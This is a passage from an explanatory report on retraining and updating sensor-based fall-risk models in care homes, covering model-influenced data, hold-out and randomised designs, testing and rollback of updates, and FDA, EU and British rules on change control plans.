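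The draw gives no information about residents at 40 per cent risk, whose risk may drift differently. Its results are also harder to interpret if residents switch groups every month, because exercises done in one month can prevent falls in the next. Keeping each resident in the same group for several months reduces this problem.

Adam and colleagues object that clinicians would not accept randomisation, because similar patients could get different predictions and clinicians would stop trusting the model. A service can avoid this by showing everyone's true score and randomising only who gets a visit. It could also randomise a reminder to consider a visit and leave the decision to the carer, one of the designs Feng and colleagues suggest for future research. Randomising reminders changes fewer decisions than randomising visits, so the service would need more residents to learn as much.

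A random draw is easiest to defend when there is a real shortage. If the physiotherapist can see only 40 of the 50 flagged residents, ten will miss out however the places are allocated. Drawing lots for the last places therefore withholds no care that the service could have provided, but the draw should not override a clinician who thinks a resident's need is urgent.

### Whether a service may withhold alerts

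Withholding an alert to collect better data may expose a frail resident to a fall that a visit would have prevented, and a broken hip can be fatal. The resident may also have agreed to sensors in her bedroom because she expected someone to respond to what they detected.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that hold-out groups look ethically doubtful but argue that refusing to use one can be worse, because a hold-out group harms only its members while a biased update gives everyone worse scores. They prove that, in a large population with continuing drift, the total harm from hold-out updating can grow more slowly than the population. If the population grows eightfold, the harm grows about fourfold. It grows at least eightfold if the provider never updates the model or retrains it on model-influenced data. In the invented service, the hold-out group has about eight extra falls a year, compared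 with 78 if the visits stop because of a retrained model.

These totals do not settle whether the service should use a hold-out group. If drift is slow, the service could avoid both harms by keeping its old model for another year. The proof concerns large populations and assumes that harm rises with the score's error, and 200 residents are far from that setting. A lower total also does not justify the harm to the residents who bear it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not apply where it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score. They consider hold-out groups easier to justify for less serious outcomes, such as tooth decay.

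Whether a provider can justify withholding sensor alerts depends largely on what it already knows about their effects. If good trials had shown that visits after alerts prevent falls, withholding them would be very hard to defend. If nobody knows whether alerts improve on carers' own judgement, or whether they lead carers to keep residents in their chairs, a resident without alerts may be no worse off. A provider that never withholds alerts may keep paying for and acting on a system that does not help.

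A reasonable compromise is to withhold the score while keeping care available to everyone. Carers can still arrange a visit for anyone who seems unsteady, and emergency alerts, such as those for a detected fall or no movement all morning, continue for all residents. The service should exclude residents at very high risk from the comparison, set an end date, and ask someone independent to stop it early if one group is clearly falling more.

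### Consent when a resident has dementia

A dementia diagnosis alone does not show that a resident cannot decide whether to take part, because she may understand a short explanation one morning and not that afternoon. Staff should explain the choice in plain terms, at a time of day that suits her, and ask again if the comparison lasts for months. If she cannot decide, local law determines who may decide for her and whether she may take part at all. A relative's agreement should not override her signs of distress or refusal.

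Leaving everyone with dementia out of the comparison would protect them from its risks, but the service would still have only model-influenced data for scoring a group whose readings and risks may differ from other residents'. A random draw near the threshold may be easier to justify for them than a full hold-out group, because it exposes them to less additional risk.

### Introducing alerts home by home

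A provider that has not yet switched on its alerts can take the milder option of introducing them to its homes in random order. Suppose it runs ten care homes and can train staff in two of them each quarter. It can then measure how often residents fall without alerts in the homes still waiting, in the same season as the homes that have them. Every home gets the system within about a year, no resident loses existing care, and the provider could not have trained all the staff at once.

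The sensors should record in every home from the beginning, with scores stored but hidden, so that homes still waiting for alerts provide sensor readings as well as fall records. Analysts have to compare homes within the same quarter. More homes receive alerts as the year goes on, so a mild spring or a new medicine policy could otherwise look like an effect of the alerts. With only ten homes, one with an unusually frail group of residents can also distort the result.

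After the last home starts using alerts, the provider cannot collect more outcomes unaffected by alerts from the same homes unless it withholds them. It can use the outcomes it already has to check the original model and estimate whether alerts help. To retrain the model three years later, it would need new data from homes that are just joining or from randomising alerts for scores near the threshold.

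## Testing, approving and reversing an update

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces, even if its training data are sound. A service can limit the harm by testing the new model on stored records, running it for a while without showing anyone its scores, and releasing it to a few homes first. If the product is legally a medical device, the maker may also need a regulator's approval for the change.

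### Setting aside a frozen test set

A frozen test set consists of past readings and outcomes that developers set aside before retraining and use only to judge the finished model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) that device makers use test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

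In the invented service, each resident has a score for every week. If developers put some of one resident's weeks in the training set and others in the test set, the model can learn that resident's habits, and the test can then overstate how well it predicts falls for new residents. All of a resident's records should therefore go into the same set. The test records should also come from a later period than the training records, because carers will use the model on later data.

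This separation leaves a small service with few falls to test on. Setting aside 40 of the 200 residents provides about 52 falls a year for testing, so an estimated sensitivity of 60 per cent has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Services that use the same model can pool their test records to get a more precise estimate.

A test set also becomes less reliable each time developers use it. Suppose an update that is no better than the old model has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If developers try ten such updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it. Somebody outside the team could hold the records and report only whether each update passed.

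### Better overall but worse in shared homes

An update can improve the average result and still harm one group. The next table compares two invented models on a year of falls. The three groups overlap, because a resident with dementia may also use a walking frame or live with a partner.

| Invented group | Falls in the year | Old model gave an alert | New model gave an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 260 | 156 (60%) | 169 (65%) |
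| Walking-frame users | 40 | 26 (65%) | 30 (75%) |
| Residents with dementia | 50 | 30 (60%) | 32 (64%) |
| Residents in shared homes | 30 | 18 (60%) | 12 (40%) |

The new model detects 13 more falls overall but six fewer in shared homes, perhaps because it relies more on night-time trips to the bathroom, which a partner also makes. With so few falls, chance could explain the loss. If the old model alone detected eight of the 30 falls in shared homes and the new model alone detected two, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time. A rule that blocks updates only for statistically significant losses would allow this one.

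A non-inferiority test requires evidence that if the new model is worse than the old one, the difference is within a set margin. Small groups of residents rarely have enough falls in a year to provide that evidence, so the service could keep the old model in shared homes until it has more data.

### How a worse model passes the test

A test set of records influenced by a model can favour the more harmful model. In the earlier example, 50 flagged residents had a 30 per cent chance of a fall without visits and an 18 per cent chance with them. A model refitted to the later outcomes, which reflected the visits, scored these residents at 18 per cent. The next table shows how the original and refitted models perform on two sets of records.

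| Invented test records | Model | Predicted fallers | Actual fallers | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With visits | Original | 20 | 14 | 0.065 |
| With visits | Retrained | 14 | 14 | 0.061 |
| Without visits | Original | 20 | 20 | 0.077 |
| Without visits | Retrained | 14 | 20 | 0.080 |

A service that tests on records from last year, when the physiotherapist was visiting, will choose the retrained model. Releasing that model stops the visits and leads to six more falls every four weeks. The c-statistic cannot be used to detect this problem, because it is the same for both models, which rank the residents in the same order. Freezing the test set does not help either, because the visits had already changed the outcomes in those records.

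The test needs outcomes from before the alerts began or from a hold-out group. If the service has neither, it can still list the residents who would lose their alerts under the new model. Here that would be all 50 people the physiotherapist visits. Before the update goes any further, a clinician should ask why the new model rates their risk as lower.

### Running the new model silently

In a silent run, the new model scores every resident each week from live data, but carers see only the old model's scores. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this shadow deployment. It places the method between tests on past patient data and a full clinical study in a range of evidence that FDA is considering for such devices.

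A silent run is useful for finding technical faults that don't show up in stored records. For example, the live system may deliver a feature a day late, or send walking speed in centimetres per second to a model that uses metres per second. The first Monday's scores also show how many alerts the physiotherapist would receive. If the old model flags 40 residents and the new one flags 43, with 34 in common, then 15 residents are flagged by only one model, and a clinician can review them in an afternoon.

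Measuring accuracy takes longer because the outcomes for scores from four Mondays take seven weeks to complete. Even then, the service will have recorded only a few dozen falls.

A silent run can have the same flaw as the test set. While the retrained model runs silently, the original model keeps sending alerts and the physiotherapist keeps visiting. The 50 residents therefore fall at a rate of 18 per cent, as the retrained model predicts. A longer silent run would only make the result look more certain. The error shows up in the fall rate only after release, when the visits stop.

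### Releasing the update to a few homes

Suppose the 200 residents live in ten care homes of 20 people, and the service releases this harmful update in two of them. Falls in those two homes would rise from 2.8 to 4 every four weeks. By the earlier method for counting falls, the excess would take about 31 weeks to reach two standard deviations, compared with about six weeks if all ten homes received the update at once.

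In both cases, about nine extra falls occur before detection. A smaller release causes fewer extra falls each week, but the harm takes proportionally longer to detect. Staged release therefore protects residents only if the service also monitors something that shows harm sooner than falls do.

The service should write down its stopping rules before the release, so that nobody adjusts them to keep an update that took months to build. The limits below are illustrative.

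| Measure in the first two homes | Stop the release if | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scores | More than one resident has no score | First Monday |
| Number of alerts | It changes by more than a third | First Monday |
| Residents receiving visits | More than one loses her alert without a clinical explanation | First Monday |
| Serious injury | A resident who lost her alert breaks a bone | Same day |
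| Falls | The cumulative sum chart signals | Usually months |

In the example, all ten flagged residents in the two homes lose their alerts on the first Monday. The second and third rules stop the release that day, before the change has caused many falls.

Choosing the first two homes at random, rather than asking for volunteers, makes them easier to compare with the other eight. Their residents should also include some people who use walking frames, some people with dementia and some couples, or the trial will provide no evidence about these groups.

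### Returning to the old version

A rollback replaces the new model with the previous one. The FDA asks makers whether they will have criteria or a plan for rollbacks. The service has to keep the old model's weights, the alert threshold, the method for calculating features, and the residents' baselines, because the scores depend on all of them.

Some changes should stay in place after a rollback. After the watch update in the earlier example, the service subtracted 0.05 m/s from readings taken with the new firmware. If engineers restore the whole system to its state before that correction, the watches will still read too high and ten slow walkers will lose their alerts again. The service should therefore store sensor corrections separately from the model and rehearse the rollback before it needs one.

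Keeping the old model running after the release, without issuing its alerts, makes it quicker to revert and shows each week which residents would get different alerts. If the service reverts, it should issue the old model's alerts immediately instead of waiting for the next Monday. While both models are running, the log of alerts and care must record which model guided each resident's care.

Reversing an update does not undo its effects on residents. A resident whose exercises stopped for three months may have become weaker, and her old score may now underestimate her risk. A physiotherapist should see anyone who lost visits because of the update.

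### How small losses add up

Suppose the service accepts any update that lowers sensitivity by no more than two percentage points compared with the previous version. Five updates that each lose two points would all pass, but together they would lower sensitivity from 60 to 50 per cent, and 26 more falls a year would happen without an alert. If the service compared each update with the original version instead, the second would fail.

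A difference of two percentage points in sensitivity is hard to detect. If two models disagree on 10 per cent of 260 falls, the difference in their sensitivity has a standard error of about two points, so a small loss can go unnoticed even with a full year of data.

An update should be tested against a fixed minimum sensitivity as well as against the original model, because the original may itself perform poorly on current data. If sensor changes had reduced the original's sensitivity to 50 per cent, a new version that also scored 50 per cent would appear to have lost nothing, but a fixed minimum, such as 55 per cent, would reject it. These checks should cover threshold changes and sensor corrections as well as retraining, because each can stop alerts to people who need them.

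The FDA recommends testing each modified device against both the original and the most recent modified version. It also asks manufacturers to describe the cumulative impact of all their planned changes.

### The US change control plan

In the United States, a maker must generally apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. To avoid repeated applications, the maker can include a predetermined change control plan describing future changes in its original application. If FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. FDA published its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts.

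| Part of the plan | What the maker specifies | Invented entry for a fall model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each change, how often it happens, and whether it is automatic and the same at every site | Refit the model's weights once a year, by hand, for all homes |
| Modification protocol | New data, retraining method and triggers, tests, pass marks, release and monitoring | Retrain after 500 new falls; lose no more than two points of sensitivity against the original |
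| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together | Fewer false alarms, but visits may make residents' risk look too low |

The guidance is not legally binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A maker that departs significantly from the plan will probably need a new application, and selling the device without one can lead to seizure or an injunction. If an update fails its preset tests, FDA expects the maker to record the failure and not implement the update. The maker may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, which leaves some room for retesting an update until it passes.

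FDA's examples show that a plan covers only specific changes. In one, intensive-care software detects when a patient becomes unstable, and the plan lets the maker retrain it to reduce false alarms if its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. The retrained model can also predict instability. The plan did not cover that ability, so the maker needs a new application before advertising it. A fall detector that learned to predict next month's falls would probably need a new application too.

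In another example, a maker of ventilator software also needs a new application because it has to determine the correct answers by a different standard from the one in its plan. A fall-monitoring service could face the same problem if its plan defined falls by carers' reports and it later used weekly telephone calls to identify them instead.

FDA recommends that makers explain how they will add or replace data so that performance reflects current patients and the current standard of care. For a fall model, once visits after alerts are part of that standard, the newest data are also the most influenced by the model. If the visits prevent falls, the residents who receive them will appear to be at low risk. A test set that meets the recommendation could therefore favour an updated model that no longer triggers the visits, unless the maker's plan also requires outcomes from people whose care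 the model did not guide.

### A wearable with an authorised plan

The FDA cleared the Empatica Health Monitoring Platform with a change control plan on 6 June 2025 (FDA, 2025). Adults wear the platform's wristband at home, and healthcare professionals later review measurements such as pulse rate, skin temperature and movement during sleep. The platform sends no real-time alerts about changes in these measurements. According to Innolitics, which summarises FDA clearances, the plan covers the algorithm that assesses the quality of blood-oxygen readings. Updating that algorithm is a much smaller task than updating a model used to decide who gets a visit.

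Care providers can check FDA's public database to see whether a product has such a plan. VitalRhythm, VitalConnect's cardiac software, received clearance without one two months before Empatica's platform was cleared (FDA, 2025).

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a completed update to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. Under the plan, the new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity, with no patient in both the training and the test data. It also had to be shown non-inferior to the previous version in subgroups. These tests are sound for a diagnosis because the software's output does not change whether a patient's lungs are scarred. They would be insufficient for a model that predicts falls, because an alert can prevent the predicted fall.

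The FDA is still working out how makers should monitor devices after release. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that makers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these tests cannot predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. It asked for replies by 1 December 2025 on how makers detect drift and what prompts them to investigate. One question is about how users' behaviour affects performance, but none mentions cases where a device's own alerts have changed the outcome.

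*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA aims to finalise within 12 months its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life.

### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the law) unless the provider specified the change in the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not state how much detail the provider must give, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in EU medical-device law. A provider may therefore have to judge the same update by two standards.

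Article 15 of the Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. This fits the case where staff watch flagged residents more closely and so record more of their falls. It fits less well when alerts prevent falls, because those alerts were correct and the bias appeared only after retraining. It is also unclear whether a model that developers refit by hand once a year "continues to learn". A careful provider would treat both cases as feedback loops.

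Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release under a written plan. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life and, where relevant, examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. For a home service, this examination could cover an infection model whose alerts also prevent falls.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

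In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. In 2023, the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for change control plans, under which makers should define planned changes clearly and be able to verify them. The principles are guidance and do not authorise any update. Since June 2025, makers selling in Great Britain have also had to follow stricter rules on monitoring their devices after sale.

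### Wellness and telecare products

Whether these rules apply depends mainly on what the maker says the product is for. US law defines a device by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and excludes some kinds of software. EU and British law also start from the intended purpose. The same motion detectors could therefore be part of a wellness product that encourages daily walking, a telecare product that alerts a daughter when her mother has not left the bedroom, or a medical device that gives a nurse an estimate of a resident's risk of illness.

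An update can turn a product into a medical device. If a telecare company adds a score that claims to detect early heart failure, it has probably created one, even if the sensors have not changed. Buyers should ask the maker to state the product's regulatory status in writing. FDA's *Medical Devices that Incorporate Sensor-based Digital Health Technology* lists authorised wearables but is not comprehensive, so a product missing from it may still be authorised.

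If a model isn't regulated as a medical device, its maker usually needs no regulator's approval before changing it. General laws on consumer protection, personal data and liability for injuries still apply. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a maker may have to pay compensation if a faulty update injures someone. The AI Act's high-risk duties can also apply to models that aren't medical devices, for instance if a public authority uses their scores to decide who qualifies for care services.

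Most of these laws apply after something has gone wrong, so the contract between the maker and the care provider matters more from day to day. It can require the maker to supply advance notice of every update, a version number with every score, and test results for people who use walking frames and people with dementia. It can also give the provider the right to delay an update or return to the old version. Without such terms, the maker could change its model without warning, and the provider might not find out until a resident who used to get visits no longer triggers an alert.
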